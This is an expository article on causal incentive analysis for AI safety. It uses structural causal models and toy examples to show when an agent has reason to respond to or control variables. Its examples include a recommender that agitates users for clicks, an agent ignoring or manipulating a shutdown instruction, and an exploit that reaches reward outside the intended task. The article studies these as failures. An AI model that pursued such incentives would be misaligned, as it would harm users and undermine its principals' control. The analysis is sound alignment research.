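# Causal incentive criteria for whether an agent optimizes what its principal cares about

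## Background: causal influence diagrams and the agents they describe

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. One node represents a decision, another represents the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximize, and the rest represent other relevant factors. The arrows run from causes to effects. Since 2019, researchers in AI safety have used these diagrams to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent has reason to respond to, and which it has reason to influence. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues in the Causal Incentives Working Group use "agent" to mean a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. Animals, people, organisations and some computer programs qualify.

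Many agents act on behalf of someone else, their principal. An employee's principal is the employer, and a recommendation algorithm's principal is the company that built it, or perhaps the people who use it. The question is whether one can tell from the causal structure of a situation what an agent is working towards, and whether that is what its principal wants. This matters in practice because designers rarely manage to write down exactly the objective they have in mind. Carey (2024) argues in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that an imperfect objective will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and in the worst case will reward a system for ignoring or manipulating an instruction to shut down.

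We can study an agent's incentives while knowing almost nothing about how it works inside. A chess player usually has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, whether the player is a person or a program. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that such predictions assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. This assumption also makes the predictions imperfect, because the theory describes optimal agents and a real system may fall short of optimal.

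### A recommender that agitates its users

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses an algorithm that picks posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, and not to use polarising content to make the user click more predictably. A simplified version with numbers is enough for most purposes.

The recommender can show plain posts or provoking posts. Plain posts get 3 clicks from their direct appeal. Provoking posts get only 2 clicks this way, but they also agitate the user, and an agitated user clicks 4 more times. The agent's utility is the number of clicks, so plain posts yield 3 and provoking posts yield 2 + 4 = 6.

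The graph has three nodes: the decision $D$ (which posts to show), agitation $A$, and clicks $U$. Arrows from $D$ to $A$ and from $A$ to $U$ form a path from the decision through agitation to clicks. A third arrow goes straight from $D$ to $U$ and represents the posts' direct appeal.

### Structural causal models

The structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, gives the arrows an exact meaning. An SCM contains endogenous variables, which the modeller wants to describe, and exogenous variables, which represent every influence the model omits. Each endogenous variable has a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with an arrow into it) and its own exogenous variable. All the randomness comes from a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Once their values are set, the functions determine the endogenous variables,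 computing each cause before its effects.

For the recommender, $A = 1$ if the posts are provoking and $A = 0$ if they are plain. $U = a(D) + 4A$, where the direct appeal $a(D)$ is 3 for plain posts and 2 for provoking ones. These equations are deterministic. If one user in ten were impossible to agitate, an exogenous variable would represent the type of user, and provoking posts would bring 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 clicks on average.

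An intervention, which Pearl writes as $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. Carey illustrates how this differs from observing that $X = x$ with a sprinkler that runs half the time and a lawn whose health usually depends on it. Seeing healthy grass should raise the probability we assign to the sprinkler being on from 0.5 to 0.9, but laying healthy turf should leave it at 0.5, because the turf has no effect on the sprinkler. The statistics alone would fit an arrow in either direction between the two variables, but only an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass gives the right answer about the turf.

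The potential response $W_x$ is the value that a variable $W$ would take under $do(X = x)$. In the recommender, $A_{\text{plain}} = 0$ and $A_{\text{provoking}} = 1$, and $U_{\text{plain}} = 3$ and $U_{\text{provoking}} = 6$.

Harder questions are about what would have happened instead of what did. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, label the three levels seeing, doing and imagining. Answering questions at the third level requires the model's functions, because probabilities alone don't determine the answers. The lawn example shows why, with Carey's numbers slightly adjusted. In one model, nine lawns in ten thrive exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the tenth thrives exactly when it is off. In another, eight lawns in ten need the sprinkler, one thrives regardless and one dies regardless. Both models give healthy grass with probability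 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off, so no experiment on the sprinkler can distinguish them. But if the sprinkler is on and the grass is healthy, the probability that the grass would have been healthy without the sprinkler is zero in the first model and one in nine in the second.

### The nested counterfactual

Several incentive concepts depend on $U_{X_d}$, the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have under decision $d$ and nothing else changed except the variables downstream of $X$. To calculate it, we run the model with decision $d$ and note the value of $X$, then return to the decision that the agent's policy selects, set $X$ to the noted value, and compute $U$. Formally, for exogenous values $\varepsilon$, $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U_x(\varepsilon)$ where $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$. Carey and colleagues give the example of the test results students would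 get if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would be with the lecture online.

For the recommender the possible combinations are these.

| Posts the user sees | Clicks, with agitation as after plain posts | Clicks, with agitation as after provoking posts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 7 |
| Provoking | 2 | 6 |

The two decisions actually produce the 3 and the 6. The 2 is $U_{A_{\text{plain}}}$ for an agent that shows provoking posts, where the posts stay provoking but the user stays calm. Without the agitation, the agent would lose 4 of its 6 clicks. The 7 is $U_{A_{\text{provoking}}}$ for an agent that shows plain posts, and no decision available to the recommender can achieve it.

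This trouble is necessary because two models can fit the same data and still give different values of $U_{A_{\text{plain}}}$. Suppose that in a rival model provoking posts have a direct appeal of 6 and agitation adds no clicks. Plain posts still leave the user calm and yield 3, while provoking posts still agitate the user and yield 6. A complete log of posts, moods and clicks would look the same under both models, and so would any experiment that varied only the posts. Yet $U_{A_{\text{plain}}}$ for the agent that shows provoking posts is 6 in the rival model and 2 in the original. Agitation explains most of the agent's success in the original model but is only a by-product of it in the rival one. To find out which model is right, someone would have to keep users calm while showing them provoking posts.

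This precision depends on "cross-world" quantities, which set a variable to one value in one part of an expression and to another value in the rest. Carey acknowledges the standing criticism that estimating them requires assumptions no experiment could test, even in principle. The problem does not arise in a toy model whose functions are known, but it does for a real recommender with real users.

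### Adding the agent

A causal influence diagram (CID) adds an agent to an SCM by sorting the nodes into decision nodes, utility nodes and chance nodes, which are all the rest. By convention, decisions are rectangles and utilities are diamonds. Unlike other arrows, an arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which concerns getting AI systems to report what they know, still uses this definition. *Agent Incentives* also requires that utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

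A CID by itself shows only which variables may affect which others. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), also specifies how. *Agent Incentives* defines a SCIM as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is a CID, $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of exogenous variables, $F$ is a set of functions, and $P$ is a distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. A SCIM differs from an SCM only in that $F$ has a function for every node except the decision, whose function the agent chooses.

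The agent fills the gap with a policy, a rule that selects a decision from the observed variables and, if the agent randomizes, from a private source of randomness. Any policy $\pi$ turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. The recommender observes nothing, so its policy is a probability $p$ of showing provoking posts. Expected clicks are $3(1-p) + 6p = 3 + 3p$, so the only optimal policy is $p = 1$.

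An agent often has several optimal policies. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and sees whether it is raining before he decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. He must turn it on when it is dry, but the grass turns green either way when it rains, so "off when it rains" and "always on" are both optimal. Definitions of incentives therefore tend to set a condition that every optimal policy must meet, because the agent could drop a behaviour that only some optimal policies share without doing any worse.

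*Agent Incentives* deals with one decision at a time, though choosing a whole policy for a long sequence of actions can count as a single decision.

### What a graph admits and what a model has

A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it. Another SCIM with the same graph may lack the incentive, even when every arrow represents a genuine effect.

A variant of the recommender model has the same three nodes and three arrows, but agitation adds 2 clicks for half the users and removes 2 for the other half, and the recommender cannot tell them apart. Agitation now affects each user's clicks but not the average. Provoking posts bring 2 clicks on average and plain posts bring 3, so the optimal agent shows plain posts. The original model has a control incentive on agitation, as defined in "What an optimal agent has reason to control", but the variant does not. Since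 both models have the same graph, the graph admits the incentive in both cases.

A graphical criterion is a condition on a graph's arrows alone that determines whether an incentive is possible. It is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever the model's numerical values. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that no model with that graph has. Even when a criterion is both, a positive result is much weaker than a negative one, because it shows only that some numerical values would produce the incentive, and the actual values may not.

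### d-separation

Whether an observation is useful to an agent depends on which variables carry information about which others, and this can be read off a graph using d-separation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to maximize a user's fitness. Fitness depends on the intake and on the user's physical activity. The program cannot observe activity, only the step count from a fitness tracker. The tracker also makes a rough estimate of walking distance from the step count alone.

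So activity has arrows to step count and to fitness, step count has arrows to the distance estimate and to the decision about intake, and intake has an arrow to fitness. Information can pass along a path in this graph against the arrows as well as with them. What matters is the arrangement at each intermediate node:

- In a chain, such as activity → steps → estimate, information passes until someone observes the middle node.
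- In a fork, such as steps ← activity → fitness, the same holds. Once activity is known, the step count adds nothing about fitness.
- In a collider, such as intake → fitness ← activity, the rule is the reverse. Information passes only if someone observes the middle node or one of its descendants. A person who eats well and is nevertheless unfit has probably been inactive.

A set of observed nodes d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Suppose the program knows the step count and its own recommendation. Every path from the distance estimate to fitness runs through the step count, as the middle of a chain or a fork, so every path is blocked and the estimate is useless to the program. Activity is unobserved, so the path from the step count through activity to fitness stays open, and the step count can help.

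If two variables are d-separated given the observed nodes, they are conditionally independent in every model with that graph; otherwise, they are dependent in at least one such model. Graphical criteria for incentives give the same asymmetric guarantee, partly because some of them build on d-separation.

### From advising decision-makers to predicting agents

Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s and were meant to help people make good decisions. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) recall how a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their founding paper, *Influence Diagrams*, republished in 2005, presents the method as a formal description that computers can process and people without technical training can understand.

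For a long time, the arrows in influence diagrams did not have to be causal. According to Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, decision analysts avoided the notion of cause largely because nobody had defined it precisely. They illustrate what this leaves out with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the bet is on heads or tails, so an ordinary influence diagram that omits the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though the bet decides whether one wins on any given toss. Heckerman and Shachter introduced "causal influence diagrams" to fix this, but their definition is weaker than the current one because it constrains only what lies downstream of the decision. *Agent Incentives* requires every arrow to be causal, since an agent may also have reason to respond to things upstream.

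In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the "functional influence diagram", which uses functions in place of probabilities, and Everitt and colleagues credit him with the idea behind the SCIM. Dawid (2014), however, recommends avoiding both potential responses and deterministic functions, an approach he considers simpler philosophically and mathematically. A separate line of work extended influence diagrams to several agents; *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces it from Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams to the structural causal games of recent years.

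In 2019 researchers began using the diagrams for a different purpose. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the leading proposals for safe general-purpose AI in this notation so that readers could compare their objectives and causal assumptions. The paper with the calorie program, from the same year, examined which nodes an agent would benefit from observing and which from controlling. *Agent Incentives* describes the change as an inversion. Earlier researchers used the diagrams to find the best decision for the decision-maker, while the newer work assumes that the agent will find it and studies what this implies for everyone else.

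The calorie paper used only probabilities. A year later, Carey and colleagues introduced the SCIM to determine which variables shape an agent's choice, which requires asking what the agent would have done if a variable had been different.

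## What an optimal agent responds to

Suppose an instruction is either "stop" or "go" with equal probability, and an agent gets utility 1 if it complies and 0 otherwise. If the agent sees the instruction, it can comply every time and get 1. If it has to guess, and goes with probability $q$, its expected utility is $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ whatever $q$ is. So seeing the instruction raises the agent's maximum expected utility by 0.5. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) and *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) use the same game with a random bit that the agent has to match.

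### Materiality and value of information

An observation is *material* if the agent would do worse without it. Let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in the model $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the arrow from the observation $X$ to the decision $D$. Then $X$ counts as material when losing the arrow lowers the maximum:

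$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}).$$

The instruction is material because 1 is greater than 0.5.

*Value of information*, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined in 1966, is the size of this difference. It also applies to variables that the agent does not currently observe, since we can add the missing arrow and see how much the agent gains:

$$\text{VoI}(X) = \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}).$$

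$X$ must not be downstream of the decision, because an agent cannot observe the consequences of its choice before choosing. For a single agent, the value of observing $X$ is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it sees. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that the value can be negative when there are several agents, because an adversary who knows that an agent has more information may play more cautiously, which may leave that agent worse off.

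*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines the value of information as a ratio rather than a difference. The ratio is 2 for a buyer who wants to buy a used car if it is good and decline it if it is a lemon. The instruction also has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. If complying yielded 10 instead of 1, the ratio would stay at 2, but the difference would rise from 0.5 to 5.

### Response incentives

Value of information measures how much an agent would gain from knowing a variable, but the agent's behaviour does not always depend on that variable. Carey and colleagues, who introduced response incentives in 2020, give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would gain a lot from knowing the altitude, but the altitude cannot affect what the pilot does.

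A policy *responds* to a variable $X$ if there is some intervention $do(X = x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

that is, for which the intervention changes the decision. $X$ has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. In the stop-or-go game the only optimal policy is to comply. Where the instruction would have been "go", the intervention $do(X = \text{stop})$ switches the decision from going to stopping, so the instruction has a response incentive.

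The agent chooses its policy before the intervention and cannot revise it afterward. Value of information, by contrast, compares the best policy for an agent that sees $X$ with the best policy for one that does not.

The agent can respond to $X$ without observing it. If the principal says "stop" whenever a visitor is in the room, bringing in a visitor changes the instruction and therefore the agent's decision. There is a response incentive on the visitor's presence even though the agent never sees who is in the room.

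An optimal policy may ignore an observation that duplicates another. Suppose the agent reads the same instruction on two screens. Neither screen is material, because the other shows the same instruction, and a policy that reads only the left screen does not respond to the right one. But every optimal policy responds to the instruction and to the two screens taken together. Carey defines materiality and response incentives for sets of variables, so the definitions can be applied to the pair.

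### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues distinguish value of information from response incentives using a hypothetical university that has a program predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the high school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. The program observes the applicant's high school and gender, and gender has no effect on grades in this example. The program's decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

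To illustrate the difference, suppose half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and each went to one of two high schools, North or South. Applicants from group A went to North with probability 0.8, and applicants from group B with probability 0.2. Nine in ten applicants from North get high grades at university, compared with one in ten from South. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

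When the program sees the high school, its best policy is to predict high grades for North and low grades for South, which is right with probability 0.9. Race has no value of information, because among applicants from the same school it has no bearing on grades, so knowing it would not improve the predictions. But race does have a response incentive, because at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of applicants would have gone to the other school if their race had been different, and every optimal policy would then have given them the other prediction.

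Now suppose the university hides the high school from the program. The program then sees only gender, so it is right half the time. Race no longer has a causal path to the prediction, so there is no response incentive on race. But race is now worth knowing, because a program that saw it would predict high grades for group A and low grades for group B, and would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

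| | Program sees the high school | Program does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Best accuracy if it also saw race | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Value of information of race | 0 | 0.24 |
| Response incentive on race | yes | no |

Everitt and colleagues recommend hiding the high school if the university wants to remove the response incentive. With these numbers, this lowers accuracy by 0.4. Because race has positive value of information in the new design, the program will have an incentive to use race if it ever gains access to it, for example through an input that unexpectedly correlates with it.

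### Reading the incentives off the graph

Usually nobody knows these probabilities, but the arrows alone can sometimes rule an incentive out. Let $\mathbf{U}^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of the decision, and let $\mathbf{O}$ be all the observations except $X$. The observation $X$ is called *nonrequisite* when

$$\mathbf{U}^D \perp X \mid \mathbf{O} \cup \{D\},$$

where $\perp$ stands for d-separation. In other words, once we know the decision and the other observations, $X$ carries no further information about any utility that the decision can affect. Otherwise $X$ is *requisite*.

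In the grade predictor, the high school is requisite because information can pass from it through education and the actual grade to accuracy. Gender is nonrequisite because its paths to accuracy are blocked. One path is a chain from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy, and knowing the predicted grade, which is the decision, blocks it. The other path is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it lets information through, but the high school is the middle of a fork and the program observes it, which blocks the path.

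To test whether a graph admits value of information for $X$, we add an arrow from $X$ to the decision if there isn't one already. The graph admits value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ is requisite in the resulting graph. This test gives the right answer for race, which is nonrequisite when the high school is observed but has an open path to accuracy when the high school is not observed.

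The *minimal reduction* $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ is the graph left after deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision $D$ admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$. Deleting the useless arrow from gender to the predicted grade leaves the path from race through the high school intact, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

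The response incentive test requires a diagram whose arrows point in the true causal direction, while value of information requires only a diagram that represents the statistics correctly. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects the forecast and the forecast affects his decision, so he has a reason to respond to the weather. A diagram with an arrow from the forecast to the weather could fit the same statistics, and the forecast would be just as valuable to him. But that diagram would have no directed path from the weather to his decision, so we would wrongly conclude that he has no response incentive on the weather.

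### Why the test is sound and complete

The test is sound if every model without the path has at least one optimal policy that does not respond to $X$. Everitt and colleagues construct such a policy by taking any optimal policy and making it treat every nonrequisite observation as if it had one fixed value. In the grade predictor, the new policy could give each applicant the prediction that the old policy gave to women from the same high school. The new policy is also optimal because gender carries no information about accuracy given the high school and the prediction, so the best prediction for a woman from North is also best for a man from North.

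By a general property of d-separation, the agent can ignore all nonrequisite observations at once. The resulting policy is therefore optimal and uses only the observations whose arrows remain in the minimal reduction. If no directed path leads from $X$ to the decision in that reduction, an intervention on $X$ cannot change what this policy does.

The criterion's completeness does not follow from the completeness of d-separation, because an observation can be correlated with utility and still be useless to the agent. If utility is $X + D$, learning $X$ changes the agent's expected utility, but the best choice is still the highest available $D$. So for every graph that has the path, the proof has to build a model in which the agent needs the observation to choose optimally. It does this by embedding a version of the stop-or-go game in the graph.

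Let $W$ be the requisite observation on the path from $X$ to the decision. There must be a control path from the decision to some utility node $U$, and an information path between $W$ and $U$ that stays open conditional on the decision and the other observations. In the simplest case, the information path has no colliders. A node on it takes the value $S = 1$ or $S = -1$ at random, and the other nodes pass this value along to $W$ and towards $U$. Utility is $U = S \cdot D$, so an agent that observes $W$ can set $D = S$ and always get a utility of 1.

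To make the decision depend on $X$ as well, we set $X = 1$ and multiply the signal by $X$ before it reaches $W$, which normally leaves the signal unchanged. Under $do(X = 0)$, the agent reads 0 whatever $S$ is, its decision is no longer correlated with $S$, and the average of $S \cdot D_{X=0}$ is 0 instead of 1. The decision must therefore differ from the one made when $X = 1$ for some settings of the exogenous variables. This is true of every optimal policy, so $X$ has a response incentive.

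Colliders require a construction similar to encryption. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent random signs and the agent has to match $B$. It sees $A$ and whether $A$ equals $B$. Either observation alone leaves $B$ at even odds, but together they determine it. With more colliders, the agent needs a longer chain of such comparisons.

van Merwijk and colleagues extend the result for value of information to graphs with several decisions, as long as the agent remembers everything from its past that is still useful. The arrows then have to be removed one at a time, since deleting one can make another useless, though the order does not affect the final graph. For agents that forget useful information the problem is harder. Carey and colleagues showed in 2024 that one condition of the strongest known criterion is necessary, but did not settle whether the others are.

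### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person's race, gender or other sensitive attribute been different. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute $A$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

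for every decision $d$, every pair of values $a$ and $a'$, and every combination of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ that can occur together with $a$. We take people who have the attribute $a$ and the observed features $\mathbf{pa}^D$, and ask whether giving them $a'$ instead would change the probability of any decision about them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in models with a single decision, $A$ has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to it. If some optimal policy does not respond to $A$, that policy is fair. Conversely, if some optimal policy is fair, then there is an optimal policy that does not respond to $A$. The fair policy itself may respond, because it may randomize, and an intervention can then change individual decisions without changing their probabilities. But the decisions it randomizes between must all be equally good,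 so replacing the random draw with a fixed choice among them yields an optimal policy that does not respond to $A$.

Checking for a response incentive is more informative than asking whether unfairness is possible. The predictor could be unfair with respect to gender or race, since both are upstream of its decision, but only unfairness with respect to race helps it predict accurately. But the absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy is fair. If exactly half the applicants from a third school got high grades, the predictor could predict high grades for the men and low grades for the women without losing accuracy.

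One might also object that some responses to a sensitive attribute are acceptable. Carey describes admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. This counts as counterfactually unfair because gender affected the outcome, but the statistician Silvia Chiappa has argued that it was not unfair as far as the college was concerned. Definitions of fairness that count only some causal paths avoid classifying this case as unfair, but someone has to decide which paths count.

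### What a principal wants the agent to respond to

Principals generally want a response incentive on their instructions, including an instruction to switch off. Without one, some optimal policy ignores the instruction, so the agent can ignore it without losing utility. An agent can see the instruction and still have no response incentive. Suppose it sees "stop" or "go" as before, but gets 1 for going and 0 for stopping whatever the instruction was. The only optimal policy is then always to go, and the instruction is nonrequisite because it can affect utility only through the decision. To create a response incentive, the designer has to make the agent's utility depend on the instruction or on something the instruction is evidence of, such as what the principal wants. Even then, the agent may respond in the wrong way. An agent that got 1 for disobeying would have the same response incentive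 and value of information (0.5) as one that got 1 for obeying.

A principal would rather the agent did not respond to some other variables. In the variant of the recommender where agitation adds 2 clicks for half the users and removes 2 for the other half, the optimal agent shows plain posts and gets 3 clicks. If it could tell the two kinds of user apart, it would provoke the users who click more when agitated, getting 4 clicks from each of them and 3 from each of the others, or 3.5 on average. A user's type therefore has a value of information of 0.5, and a recommender that observed the type would have a response incentive on it.

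The designers could withhold this information from the recommender, but they would also have to watch for other data that reveal it, such as a user's past clicks. Everitt and colleagues note that value of information and response incentives give only clues about when a system has an incentive to use one variable as a proxy for another, and that the exact conditions are still unknown.

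## What an optimal agent has reason to control

If the recommender could set a user's agitation directly, it would show plain posts and agitate the user anyway. This would bring 3 + 4 = 7 clicks, one more than the 6 it gets from provoking posts. The ability to set agitation is therefore worth 1 click, which is agitation's *value of control*.

### Value of control

In general, the value of control of a variable $X$ is the amount by which the agent's maximum expected utility would rise if the agent could choose the function for $X$ as well as its own policy:

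$$\text{VoC}(X) = \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}].$$

Here $g^X$ is a *soft intervention*, which replaces the function for $X$ with another function of the same inputs. An ordinary intervention $do(X = x)$ is the special case where the new function is constant. The value of control is never negative, because the agent can keep the original function.

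To see why constants are not enough, suppose the agent in the stop-or-go game hears its instruction over a bad line that swaps "stop" and "go" one time in five. The agent does what it hears and gets an average utility of 0.8. Fixing the message at "go" would lower this to 0.5, because the agent would have to guess. Repairing the line so that the message always equals the instruction would raise it to 1, so the message has a value of control of 0.2. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in the calorie paper, where better firmware for the fitness tracker would make the step count more accurate. They call this control for information, as opposed to direct control, such as getting the user to exercise more.

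A graph admits value of control for $X$ if and only if $X$ is not the decision and the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. The path may run through the decision, as it does for the message on the bad line. The tracker's estimate of walking distance, for example, is useless to the calorie program, so the reduction removes any arrow from the estimate to the decision, and improving the estimate would gain nothing.

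To prove that the criterion is sound, suppose the reduction contains no such path, and apply any soft intervention $g^X$. The intervention adds no arrows, so the changed model still has an optimal policy that ignores every nonrequisite observation. Under that policy, $X$ has no effect on utility, so the policy does equally well without the intervention, and the agent gains nothing from it.

To prove that the criterion is complete, we need a model with positive value of control for every graph that has the path. If the path does not go through the decision, let $X$ be 0 and let each later node on the path copy the one before it. Setting $X$ to 1 then raises utility from 0 to 1. If the path goes through the decision, we can reuse the model from the response incentive proof, where the agent's signal is multiplied by $X$. This time $X$ starts at 0, which makes the signal 0, so the agent would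 gain by setting $X$ to 1.

### Where value of control misleads

The calorie paper called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would always have this incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games and gets utility 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Control over the resignation would then be worth 0.4, but we could not use that value to predict the program's moves.

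An agent can have reason to control a variable that it cannot influence, if the variable affects its utility. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe an agent that sees the state of its environment and then acts. The state and the action determine the next state, which determines the reward. The agent has reason to control both states, but it can only influence the second.

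The calorie paper acknowledges that we may wish gravity were weaker even though we can't do much about it. But Everitt and colleagues also give a reason to care about variables that seem out of reach: the model may be wrong about what the agent can do. The right sequence of moves can make Super Mario run arbitrary code, and in principle an agent could use this to maximize its reward without completing the game. Value of control shows which variables an agent would have reason to influence if it found a route that the designers had missed.

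Value of control can also be zero for a variable that the agent relies on completely. Suppose plain and provoking posts both get 2 clicks from their direct appeal, and agitation still adds 4. The recommender shows provoking posts because the agitation they cause raises clicks from 2 to 6. It would gain no clicks from being able to set agitation directly, because the users are already agitated.

### The instrumental control incentive

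Carey and colleagues therefore proposed a different test, based on what the agent's decision achieves through the variable. They called it a "control incentive". It is now called an *instrumental control incentive* (ICI), to emphasise that the agent controls the variable as a means to something else, and not as a side effect.

A decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is a combination of observed values that has a positive probability. A model has an ICI on $X$ in the context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative decision $d$ for which

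$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the utility the agent gets, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is what it would get if it made the same decision but $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$. The condition is that their expected values differ in that context.

The recommender observes nothing, so it has only one context, and its only optimal policy is to show provoking posts, which yields 6 clicks. If $d$ is the decision to show plain posts, $\mathcal{U}_{A_d}$ is 2, because the posts are still provoking but the user is as calm as plain posts would leave them. The two values differ, so the recommender has an ICI on agitation. The values are again 2 and 6 when both kinds of post have a direct appeal of 2, so the recommender still has an ICI, which reflects its reliance on agitation, even though the value of control is zero.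 In the chess example, no move makes the opponent resign immediately, so $X_d = X$ for every move $d$. Both expected values are therefore 0.6, and there is no ICI.

The definition requires only that the two expected values differ, whichever is larger and however small the gap.

### Contexts and ties

An agent can have an ICI in one context and not in another. The calorie paper discusses a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answers turn out to be correct. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of failing if the system predicts failure and a 30% chance if it predicts survival. A prediction of failure then has a 90% chance of being correct and a prediction of survival has a 70% chance, so the optimal system predicts failure. If it predicted failure but the company's chance of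 failing stayed at 30%, the prediction would have only a 30% chance of being correct. The system therefore has an ICI on the company's fate when asked about the company. When asked whether it will rain tomorrow, it has no ICI on the weather, because its answer does not affect the weather.

Carey's thesis fixes the context before considering the optimal policies, while the 2020 paper allows a different context for each policy. Both versions give the same result on whether a model has an ICI in at least one context, because the agent's best choice in one context does not depend on what it does in the others. If every context had an optimal choice without the effect, the agent could combine these choices into an optimal policy that has the effect in no context.

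As with response incentives, the condition must hold for every optimal policy. Suppose a salesperson gets a bonus for meeting a target or for persuading the manager to waive it, and either approach is certain to work. A salesperson who relies on the waiver would lose the bonus without it, but one who meets the target gets the bonus either way. Meeting the target is therefore an optimal policy that does not depend on the waiver, so there is no ICI on the waiver. The salesperson may still try to persuade the manager, but could leave the manager alone without losing the bonus.

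### The effect that runs through one variable

Statisticians who study *mediation*, the ways in which a cause brings about its effect through intermediate variables, call the difference between the two expected values in the definition of an ICI a *natural indirect effect*. In the recommender, switching from provoking to plain posts changes the number of clicks by 3 − 6 = −3 in total. We can split this change in two using the table of nested counterfactuals in the background section:

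- The indirect effect is the change from calming the user while the posts stay provoking, 2 − 6 = −4.
- The direct effect is the change from showing plain posts while the user stays agitated, 7 − 6 = 1.

The two effects add up to the total of −3 because agitation adds the same number of clicks to either kind of post. If agitation doubled the clicks instead, the two effects would not generally add up to the total.

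Carey and colleagues note that there is an ICI on $X$ exactly when, under every optimal policy, the average natural indirect effect through $X$ is nonzero for some alternative decision in some context. Individual effects can cancel out in this average, as they do in the variant of the recommender where agitation adds 2 clicks for half the users and removes 2 for the other half. If these users saw plain posts but were as agitated as after provoking ones, half would click 5 times and half would click once, for an average of 3, the same as when they are calm. So there is no ICI on agitation, although agitation would change every user's behaviour.

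*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) restates the definition as a thought experiment to test whether an agent wants to control a variable $X$ that it can already influence. The agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second has all the decision's other effects. There is an ICI on $X$ if the first copy makes a difference to utility. Giving the agent full control over $X$ would only measure value of control again.

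For the recommender, the first copy determines whether the user becomes agitated and the second determines the posts' direct appeal. The agent normally sets both to "provoking". Switching the first to "plain" reduces clicks from 6 to 2, so the copy that acts through agitation matters.

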